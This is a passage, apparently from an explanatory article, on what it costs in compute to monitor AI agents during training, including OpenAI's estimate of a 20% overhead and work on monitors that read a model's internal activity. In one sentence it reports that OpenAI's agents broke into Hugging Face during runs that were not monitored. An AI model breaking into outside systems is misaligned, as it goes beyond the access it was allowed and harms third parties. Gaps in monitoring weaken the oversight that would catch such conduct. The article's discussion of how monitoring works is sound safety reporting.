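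Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that it needs about 20% of the compute used for the inference being monitored. At that rate, monitoring all 4,096 chips that generated rollouts in Microsoft AI's largest run would take about 820 more chips and make the cluster 17% larger. A company short of chips could have used them for more training, which helps explain why OpenAI did not monitor every run before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

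Lindsey's team is working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity, so that developers would depend less on what the model writes.
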